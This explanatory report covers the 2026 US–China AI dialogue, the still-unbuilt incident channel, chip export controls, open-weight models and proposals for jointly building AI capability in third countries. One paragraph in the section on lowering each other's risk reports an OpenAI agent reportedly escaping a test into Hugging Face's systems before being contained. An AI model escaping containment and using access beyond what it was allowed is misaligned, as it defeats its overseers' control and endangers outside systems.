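# US–China dialogue on AI governance and a joint framework for building AI capability in third countries

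## What the dialogue and the third-country proposal are

The United States and China have the two most capable AI industries, and since September 2026 their governments have again had an official channel for talking about AI. This raises the questions of whether they can govern AI risks together, by agreeing on rules and practices that direct and limit how each develops and uses the technology, and whether they could jointly help other countries develop AI.

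A third country here means any country other than the United States and China, in practice mostly developing countries. A joint framework would be an agreed set of rules and roles under which both powers support AI in those countries. They could do as little as tell each other about planned projects, or go as far as paying for a data centre together.

Rivals may well cooperate to avoid an accident that would hurt both, yet refuse to cooperate in countries where each is trying to win customers and friends. Progress in the dialogue is therefore only weak evidence that the third-country framework would work.

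### From dialogue to joint programme

A dialogue is an exchange of views that requires no concessions and creates no obligations. Both governments describe the September 2026 channel as an exchange of views. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of summit outcomes, gives its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the White House's wording, which is nearly the same but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve that term for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, which is not what the White House means. Washington calls the channel the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. According to CBS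 News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, though the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

The trade deal that the two presidents struck in South Korea in late 2025 came out of a negotiation, in which each side offers something it would rather keep. China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States postponed a rule against affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms to November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

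An agreement creates commitments that each party can accuse the other of breaking. The reciprocal tariff cut of $30 billion in Xinhua's list is an example. On AI, the list's only commitment beyond the talks themselves is to set up an incident channel, a direct line that each government would use to alert the other to a serious AI incident. The list doesn't limit what either side may build. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement.

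AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This result is hard to classify because it is more than an exchange of views, but a television interview gives neither side a text to hold the other to.

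A joint programme is shared work, usually with shared staff or money. Xinhua's list includes two examples. The American and Chinese militaries cooperate in searching for the remains of missing American servicemen in China, and the two countries' drug investigators have worked cases together and arrested dozens of suspects. The 2026 dialogue is well short of an agreement or a joint programme. A joint framework for third countries would have to be at least an agreement, because each power would accept rules about what it offers and to whom. Its fuller versions would be joint programmes.

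Unlike the officials in these examples, the experts and former officials in track two talks do not speak for their governments. Brookings' podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a track two dialogue with Chinese counterparts on AI and national security. That dialogue dates back to about 2019, well before the two governments announced their first AI channel in late 2023. The format lets participants try out ideas without conceding anything on a government's behalf, but none of them can commit a government to anything or spend its money.

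Participants first have to agree on which AI issues to discuss, whichever track the talks run on. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary on the channel announced in 2023, said that "AI" in such meetings covered everything from self-driving cars and autonomous weapons to face-swapping apps, and urged officials to pick a few specific problems. Bessent has since named one, saying in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing AI models.

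### What it means to build a country's AI capability

Capability building, which UN and Chinese documents call "capacity-building", means helping a country to run, adapt, build and oversee AI itself. What this involves depends on the part of the technology. An AI service, such as an agriculture ministry's telephone line that answers farmers' questions in a local language, needs several layers: electricity at the bottom, then chips and data centres, models, data, applications, and the skilled people who keep the rest running.

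To use such a service, the country needs power and an internet connection for the phones. Only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet, according to *An Open Door*, a study of AI in developing countries by the Washington think tank CSIS. To host the service at home, the country also needs enough electricity to run a data centre day and night. Data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, by the figures CSIS cites, not far below the 430 to 500 that all the households of sub-Saharan Africa may use in 2030. Building at this layer means adding power stations and grid, while overseeing it means deciding which data centres may connect and who pays for the lines.

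At the most basic level of capability in chips and data centres, a ministry rents time on somebody else's machines. At the next level, it can configure the machines for its own jobs, and at the level above that, the country owns and runs the data centre. Almost no country can design the chips. Oversight requires the legal authority and practical means to find out who the data centre's customers are and to cut one off.

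A model is the trained program that produces the answers. Using one means sending it questions. Adapting one usually means fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a modest number of the country's own examples, such as past exchanges between farmers and advisers. Building one means training it from scratch, which hardly any country can afford to do for frontier models, the most capable at a given time. CSIS cites an estimate that the cost of frontier models has grown two- to threefold a year for nine years; even doubling every year multiplies the cost by about 500 over that period. Small language models are more realistic to build, and by CSIS's figures they take less than a fifth of the energy to run that a large one does. To oversee a model, a country must be able to test it before a ministry relies on it, which for farm advice requires people who know both the language and the crops.

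Adapting a model depends on data. A country can use a foreign model without contributing any data, but it cannot fine-tune one on local farming questions that nobody has recorded. CSIS notes that thin datasets already limit models for agriculture and disasters. Building capability at this layer is slow institutional work that involves surveys, archives and agreements on who may use which data. Privacy law and its enforcement provide the oversight.

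The application is the part the farmer uses. A foreign firm may supply it complete, or local programmers may adapt it or write their own. In each case, someone in the ministry should be able to collect complaints about bad advice and take the service offline.

Every layer depends on people, who can leave the country. According to CSIS, Argentina's president wants the country to be the region's AI powerhouse, but budget cuts in education and science have helped drive its best engineers abroad. Oversight depends almost entirely on people. Twelve countries published new AI strategies in 2024, more than half of them low- or middle-income, but they still need staff who can test models.

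A country can therefore be strong in one layer and have no presence in the next. Capability building also differs from "sovereign AI" in that it does not require independence. CSIS loosely defines sovereign AI as a country's effort to develop, control and govern its own AI without depending entirely on foreign support. A practical test is what the country could still do if the foreign supplier left.

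A country that rents everything it needs for AI from a foreign cloud company can use AI, and many cloud services also let customers fine-tune models. But if the company withdraws, or its government orders it to, a ministry's telephone service that relies on the rented model stops the same day. The ministry keeps its data, its application code and whatever its staff have learned. Whether renting counts as capability building therefore depends on what the staff learn. A bare subscription builds very little, but a contract can build more by training local engineers and letting the ministry take its data elsewhere. Oversight is weak in either case because the provider can usually change the model behind the service, so last month's test results may not apply to this month's version.

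A country that runs a foreign open-weight model on its own machines is better placed. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set by training, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. The developer cannot switch it off. The country can freeze one version, test it for as long as it likes and fine-tune it. It still cannot see the training data unless the developer published that too, and it cannot make the next version. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, it takes 2.8 terabytes of memory just to hold the model, or 28 chips with 100 gigabytes each. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would halve the number of chips. Such a country can run, adapt and to a fair extent oversee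 AI, but it cannot build a model of that class, and it depends on foreign suppliers for chips rather than on a foreign company to run the model.

### Chips, open weights and export controls

Chips matter because training and running large models takes enormous amounts of computing power (compute), and specialised chips supply nearly all of it. Chips are also where the United States has the clearest hold over China. By CSIS's count, only two of 22 models that Chinese laboratories developed on their own in 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. China is investing heavily in its own chips, so that proportion may rise. For now, though, a developing country that wants to own large amounts of compute will usually be dealing with American technology, and so with American law, whoever sells it the machines.

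Open-weight models let a country skip the most expensive step, training, because somebody else has already paid for it. Fine-tuning costs little by comparison. Advocates at a CSIS roundtable added that openness lets more people find a model's faults. Critics answered that it also gives malicious users access. CSIS mentions a potential Chinese military tool based on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. Both sides are right, which is a difficulty for any joint framework because publishing the weights brings both the benefits and the risk. It is probably the cheapest help a rich country can give a poor one, but nobody can withdraw the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

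Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring specified goods and technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has tightened them, with some reversals, to keep companies headquartered in China from getting the compute for frontier models, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said its latest rule aims to stop customers from getting around the controls by remotely using data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

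A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might be sent on to other countries. It exempts qualifying buyers that have their headquarters or parent company in the US. A Brazilian university that wants its own cluster therefore needs a licence, while an American cloud company building one in Brazil may not. Whatever its merits as security policy, the exemption favours renting computing power over owning it. CSIS had earlier warned that side effects of this kind could push developing countries towards China.

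The dialogue is unlikely to cover any of this. Brookings' roadmap called using the earlier channel to settle export controls a nonstarter, and three years later the dispute continues. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed chip restrictions among the unresolved issues.

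### Where the two powers stand in late 2026

American companies have the strongest models, but Chinese companies have the best open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

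Other estimates are larger. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind and found them drastically cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months, with export controls among the causes. The estimates differ partly because they were made on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and by Raschka's measure that gap grows by a day each day until a successor appears. The comparison also excludes unreleased models.

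For a developing country, a lag of three months, or even nine, may matter less than price and the freedom to modify. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The United States and China each have something that third countries want and the other supplies less well, which is one reason people propose that the two help those countries jointly. The official dialogue has resumed, but the third-country framework remains a proposal, and none of the eight outcomes Xinhua published in September concerns AI in other countries.

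## How the official talks began, lapsed and resumed, 2023 to 2026

The first official AI channel came out of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023, held at a country estate south of San Francisco during that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Their main business was to reopen contact between the two militaries and to get Chinese help against the fentanyl trade. The White House said in its readout (its published account of the meeting) that the leaders wanted to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. Beijing's readout listed an intergovernmental AI dialogue among the results. Neither government named a date, an agenda or anyone to lead the talks.

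Settling those details took six months. In Bangkok in January 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold a first meeting that spring. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in Beijing in April that the meeting would take place within weeks.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The delegations met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the White House's National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. American officials had told reporters beforehand that they would discuss risk but would not offer technical collaboration or negotiate over American policies, which in practice meant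 export controls.

The two governments issued separate readouts and no joint statement. Both reported that the delegations had explained their approaches to AI risk. The Americans added that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese added that they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and that they wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. Neither government announced a second meeting.

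A common explanation for this thin result is that the delegations did not match. The Americans brought staff who worked on the technology and wanted to discuss how advanced models might fail or be misused. The Chinese delegation was led by a diplomat who managed relations with the United States, and for whom chip restrictions were a natural subject. The difference is easy to exaggerate, since Chhabra and Center were policy officials themselves and the Chinese delegation also included people from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. But the head of a delegation largely decides what it talks about, and someone responsible for the whole relationship has little reason to spend the day on testing methods.

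A second round never took place. In its account of Sullivan's visit to Beijing in August 2024, China mentioned holding one at a suitable time. By then the US election was approaching, and Beijing could not know whether the next administration would want to continue the talks.

Biden and Xi made the two governments' most specific statement about AI in this period when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, again on the margins of APEC. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and called for prudence in developing military AI. Neither government signed anything, but both included the nuclear statement in their readouts, so each can cite the other's own words.

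The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves out AI that might inform that decision, such as software that sorts satellite data for signs of a launch, and it has no provision for checking that either side complies. Neither side probably had to concede much, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make the decision. The statement mattered as a precedent because it showed that the two governments could agree on a sentence about AI and publish it in parallel.

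### Twenty-eight months without a round

The Geneva channel stayed idle after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October and agreed to the trade truce, but they did not revive the AI talks. The next official exchange on AI with a published record came two years and four months after Geneva.

The Beijing summit of May 2026 laid some of the groundwork for the AI dialogue. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the leaders chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment there, two standing bodies with which the AI dialogue could later be compared. It is less clear what they agreed on AI. Ng credits the Beijing and Washington summits together with an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, but does not specify what each summit contributed. The earliest published text that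 commits the Trump administration and Beijing to a dialogue and an incident channel dates from September.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Officials took up AI again on 20 September 2026, as an addition to trade talks in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American team, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua dispatch published by China Daily, mentions AI only in its headline and its last sentence, which reports that the teams also discussed AI-related issues. It names no AI official on either side.

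The American press reported more detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) says the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security. That would have set a loose threshold, but it does not appear in the texts the governments published six days later.

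Xi's state visit, his first trip to Washington in more than a decade, ran from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the main talks, Trump lowered expectations, writing that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) relays the remark from Bloomberg. Trump's account of China's position was at best incomplete, because Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House the same day while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

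What the leaders agreed on limits neither country's AI, which fits Trump's remark. The White House released its account, the *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit, late on Friday 25 September, and Xinhua's list followed on 26 September. The two governments' passages on AI are three sentences each and match closely, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording.

| | White House, passage on AI | Xinhua, passage on AI |
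|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, still to be set up | Agreed, still to be set up |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
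| Who leads the dialogue | Not named | Not named |
| Third countries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Of these differences, the name has drawn the most attention but probably matters least. The Korea Times reported that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the term, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era of super intelligence. Beijing has not followed, and Chinese official texts still used "AI" in November. The difference would matter if an official had to decide quickly whether a malfunctioning but ordinary system had caused an "SI incident".

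"In November" fixes the month, while "by November" sets a deadline that an October meeting would also have met. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they must have thought one had already taken place. The New York talks are the obvious candidate, though the summit itself may have counted. If it was New York, the first session of the 2026 dialogue consisted of trade officials discussing AI at the end of a trade meeting.

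Officials could still raise third countries under "benefits", which is a broad word, but nothing obliges them to.

Xinhua's list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This is separate from the incident channel, and the list does not connect it with AI. The distinction would matter in an emergency, because a military AI system that behaved dangerously near the other side's forces could fall under the memorandum, the incident channel, both or neither.

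Within days, the two governments had described the dialogue differently. Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan also quotes his rejection of any "globalist scheme of control". His position limits the American mandate. It leaves room for the two governments to warn each other about accidents, but he seems less likely to accept a body that sets rules for everyone. Kratsios did not address whether a joint framework for third countries would be acceptable, and the answer depends on how it is built.

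### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. Besides the exchange on pre-release testing of advanced models, he expected the two sides to compare ways of keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The Straits Times paraphrased him as saying that the two sides "had agreed to establish" the channel for serious incidents, so it was apparently still a plan six weeks after the summit. He also warned that nobody should have illusions about how far the two countries' interests differ.

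Testing before release was new, since the September texts contain nothing so specific and Chinese officials had not publicly promised it. Even if the agenda Bessent described is sound, that does not show that anyone has begun to carry it out.

Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit China was hosting. New American chip restrictions had just soured the mood. The opening remarks Ng reports covered friendship, the Strait of Hormuz, Iran, trade and farm sales. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng it was easier to show results on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

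Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese written account of the meeting, separates what the two sides agreed from what each leader said. According to the account, they agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi gave China's position on AI, telling Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against its safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account attributes no remark on AI to Trump, and it does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel, guardrails or military uses of AI.

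The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) recaps an interview that Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen.

The stronger claims about Shenzhen all came from spoken remarks. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A news aggregator's summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Yet Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

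These reports are compatible if Trump meant limits that the two countries would agree between themselves rather than rules for the world. That would also match what Kratsios had written in September, but it would be a shift from Trump's position on the morning of the Washington summit, when he expected no guardrails at all. Without a list of the guardrails or a Chinese text that mentions them, it is hard to tell whether Trump had changed his policy or was only describing it differently.

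Bessent's claim about military decisions, made on CNBC the day after the meeting, is more definite, but AsiaOne quotes him describing the rule in three different ways during the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved.

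Those rules would permit very different things. Under the first, a person would have to take part when a ship's automated defences choose which incoming missile to shoot at, a choice that may have to be made within seconds. Under the last, a commander could approve an operation in the morning and let software pick the targets for the rest of the day. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a person who only glances at a screen is still involved. The Lima statement was much narrower, but each government published its sentence on nuclear weapons. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included the Shenzhen agreement.

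Beijing has good reason to welcome the general idea, because Xi has repeatedly called for human control. So Bessent's account may well be accurate, though only the American side has described the exchange.

### What happened to the November exchange and the incident channel

In the September texts, both governments promised another exchange in or by November. There is no published account of a separate session that month with its own delegations and agenda. Officials may have met quietly, and the lack of press coverage is weak evidence because both governments might prefer to keep the channel private. But they had announced the exchange in advance, which gave them a reason to mention it afterwards.

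More likely, the leaders' meeting was itself the exchange. The Korea Times read the White House text this way in September, and Bessent's statement that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue is consistent with that reading. If so, the two governments kept their promise only minimally. The leaders discussed AI during an hour that also had to cover Taiwan, trade and Iran, which left too little time to compare methods for testing models.

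The Board of Trade is an example of a working US–China body. The leaders chartered it in May and put it into operation in September, and officials held its first meeting by video conference on 13 November. Ng reports that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting on the day of the Shenzhen summit and said a working group on agriculture would meet soon. The public record shows no dated, officially confirmed first meeting of the AI dialogue. But the board first met about six months after it was chartered, and a dialogue set up in late September would not reach that age until late March 2027.

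No published source shows that the incident channel is working either. In every official description, from the September texts to Bessent's speech, it is something the two countries agreed to establish. Berkowitz noted at the outset that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. The channel needs answers to both questions and an office on each side that responds when contacted.

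Berkowitz mentions that some have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum on that line on 20 June 1963, with an annex that specified the cable route and the teleprinters, and the line opened ten weeks later, on 30 August. Ten weeks have now passed since the White House announced the AI channel. The technical part should be easier today, since an alert could go by ordinary secure telephone or email. It is harder to decide what each government would admit to the other, and the two have published nothing on that.

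### Have the talks restarted?

Officials and journalists often say the AI talks have resumed. The two governments use "established" and "establishment" in their texts, which is more accurate in one respect, because the people and ministries involved are almost entirely different from those at Geneva. A working channel would normally have a mandate, named leads, technical participants, a calendar and some outputs. The 2026 dialogue clearly has a mandate and has parts of some of the others.

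Its mandate is sound because both leaders approved it and their governments published nearly identical statements of its purpose, which is more than Biden and Xi did in 2023. But it covers only an exchange of views.

The leads have to be inferred, because neither government named a head of delegation in its summit text, though both did for Geneva. Bessent has acted as the American lead in all but title, and He Lifeng headed the only Chinese team on record as having discussed AI with him at official level. Both men are senior, meet often and can settle matters that Chhabra, Center and Yang would have had to refer upwards in 2024. But they also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, so if the trade truce broke down, the AI talks could easily break down too, even if neither government had any complaint about AI.

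The 2026 dialogue has had less technical participation than the Geneva talks. The New York dispatch names a vice-premier, a treasury secretary and a trade representative, and no account of the meetings since then mentions anyone whose job is evaluating models. Leaders and finance officials can open a channel without such people, but they cannot carry out the exchange on pre-release testing that Bessent described, because somebody has to know which tests a government runs, what the results mean and which details would help an attacker.

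The governments had set only one date for the dialogue, and it is unclear whether they kept it. Stan calls the dialogue regular, but the published wording sets no frequency or further session. The next occasion is the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In the September list, both leaders said they intended to attend each other's summits. Trump said on 5 December that Xi was coming, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), which cites no confirmation from Beijing. As of that date, a meeting between the two leaders was likely.

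AI will compete with trade for the leaders' time there. They left the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be discussed in Miami, according to AsiaOne, and the truce expires on 10 January 2027. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, so the two leaders are more likely to make progress in a private conversation than through the summit's declaration.

The September texts are a modest advance on Geneva, which produced no shared commitment, because both governments have now promised in writing to set up an incident channel. The guardrails and the military rule from Shenzhen could also become outputs if a Chinese text confirmed them. The easiest way to show that the dialogue works would be for each government to name the office that will receive the other's alerts and to publish a definition of an incident. Neither government has announced either step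 after ten weeks, though neither step would require them to slow down their AI industries or reveal how their models work.

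## Which AI risks the two rivals could manage together

Washington and Beijing agreed in September to exchange views on AI risks but did not publish a list of them. Experts in both countries have proposed their own. Most of their proposals rest on an argument for cooperation that doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. It has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI would hit both countries.
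2. Each government can lower the other's risk of those harms.
3. Doing so gives away little advantage in the competition between them.
4. Each can tell whether the other is complying, or loses little if it is not.

If all four premises hold for a subject, two rivals should be willing to cooperate on it out of self-interest. The United States and the Soviet Union did so during the Cold War when they worked to prevent accidental nuclear detonations (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). If a premise fails, the two sides need something else to make up for it, such as trust or a payment. The argument is therefore most useful for choosing which subjects to cooperate on.

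### Whether both governments fear the same harms

A government can fear its rival more than it fears AI accidents and still want to avoid accidents. Bessent has spent much of the year setting up talks about them, although he considers China getting ahead a bigger risk. Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that he told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that this was the biggest risk of AI, ahead of safety and job losses. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that he warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

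Chinese officials and state-linked writers have also discussed extreme risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, collected examples from around the May summit in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in its newsletter, aisafetychina. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". The official newspaper People's Daily named AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge the two countries share. The strongest warning came from writers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, who said that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could lead the world towards governing it.

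A speech by Xi carries more weight than a think-tank essay because it is policy. In July he devoted one of the four parts of his World AI Conference address in Shanghai to safety and called for early warning and emergency response systems, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. But general calls for human control are easy to make, and Xiao, who is deputy head of a security research centre at Beijing's Tsinghua University, points out that the Chinese government has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves Americans to propose many of the topics.

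Siddiqui and colleagues compared the two countries more systematically, using 44 policy and corporate documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risks or governance approaches they covered. Two authors then independently rated how far the countries overlapped in each category, and settled disagreements by discussion. They called overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed in part but with important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different views.

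Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap between the US and China on two of eight categories of risk: unreliable systems, and users who don't know enough about the system they are dealing with. They rated the overlap moderate on five others and weak only on privacy. The countries agreed less on what to do. Of 13 governance approaches, only using AI to improve safety and bringing interested parties together showed strong overlap.

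Those approaches are both hard to disagree with, as is the goal of reliable systems. Dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, matter more to the dialogue, and the two countries' views on them overlapped moderately. One Chinese institute that tests models classified hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the question was instead how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. Evaluators using these two definitions could test the same model and report on different things.

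The comparison is now out of date on both sides. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has rescinded. In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework that covers loss of control and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. This brings China's written position closer to the American position of 2024. The American position has narrowed since then, as Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced models deals mainly with cyberattacks.

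### Whether each can lower the other's risk

Xiao suggests child protection and employment as perhaps the least politically sensitive subjects for the talks. She is probably right, but two countries can face the same harm without being able to help each other. Chinese officials, for example, can do almost nothing about how American children use chatbots. A session on child protection might still create goodwill and a few ideas for domestic policy.

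A government that fears AI-assisted hacking can harden its own networks, and will probably gain more from that than from any meeting with its rival. But some dangers begin inside the other country, where only that country's government can act early. If a Chinese company is about to publish a model that could help people make a pathogen, Beijing can stop the release, but neither government can withdraw the model once its weights are public.

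Xiao's own example is less convincing. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the responders contained it with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Xiao takes this as evidence for international cooperation, but it is better evidence for open-weight models than for diplomacy, because anyone could download the Chinese model and nothing in her account required the two governments to talk to each other.

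### What cooperation gives away

Even if both countries gain from an arrangement, one may refuse because the other gains more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains, and a simple formula describes it:

U = own gain − k × rival's gain

U is the value a government places on an outcome, and k is how much it minds its rival's gains. When k is 0, it doesn't care what the rival gets, and when k is 1, a one-point gain for the rival cancels out a one-point gain of its own.

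Suppose an incident alert is worth 10 to each country, because it prevents an accident that would hurt both, and having no alert is worth 0. These numbers and those below are illustrative. Each government values the alert at 10 − 10k, which is above zero when k is below 1, so both accept it in that case.

Suppose a joint project in a foreign market would earn the United States 4 and China 5, while working apart would earn each of them 3. If each country subtracts k times its rival's gain from its own, the United States values the joint project at 4 − 5k and working apart at 3 − 3k, so it accepts only if k is below 0.5. China, with the larger share, accepts at any k below 2. The United States might therefore turn down a project that would make both countries richer.

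In both cases, a government accepts if k is smaller than its own extra gain divided by its rival's. The absolute size of the gains makes no difference. The United States would accept an alert worth 10 to itself and 20 to China if k were below 0.5, the same threshold as for the market project. China could make the market project easier for the United States to accept by giving it half a point. Each side would then get 4.5, and the American threshold would rise to 1.

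Nobody knows what k is for either government, and it probably varies by subject. Bessent's remarks suggest it is high for anything that strengthens China's AI industry. A k above 1 for accidents would be strange, because the government would then prefer a disaster that struck both countries equally to no disaster.

Information that helps prevent an accident can also help a competitor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites a opposing view from Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who argued that Washington learns through talks where Chinese AI is going, what has failed and where it is vulnerable. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that information leaks in both directions, not that leaks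 are rare, and the side that knows more still has more to lose. Chu also mentioned exploiting the vulnerabilities, which is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

Bessent said in June that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI because America was ahead, and that it therefore had to stay ahead. If that is the whole reason, China's interest should fade as it catches up. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent by October. Beijing agreed to a dialogue in May and again in September, as the gap was narrowing. This is some evidence against Bessent's theory, but not decisive, because America was still ahead both times.

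### Whether either side can check

Most promises about AI are hard to verify. Satellites can photograph both missile silos and data centres, but a picture of a data centre won't reveal whether the laboratory inside skipped a safety test or trained a model past an agreed limit. The argument for cooperation therefore has to rely on arrangements where cheating does little damage.

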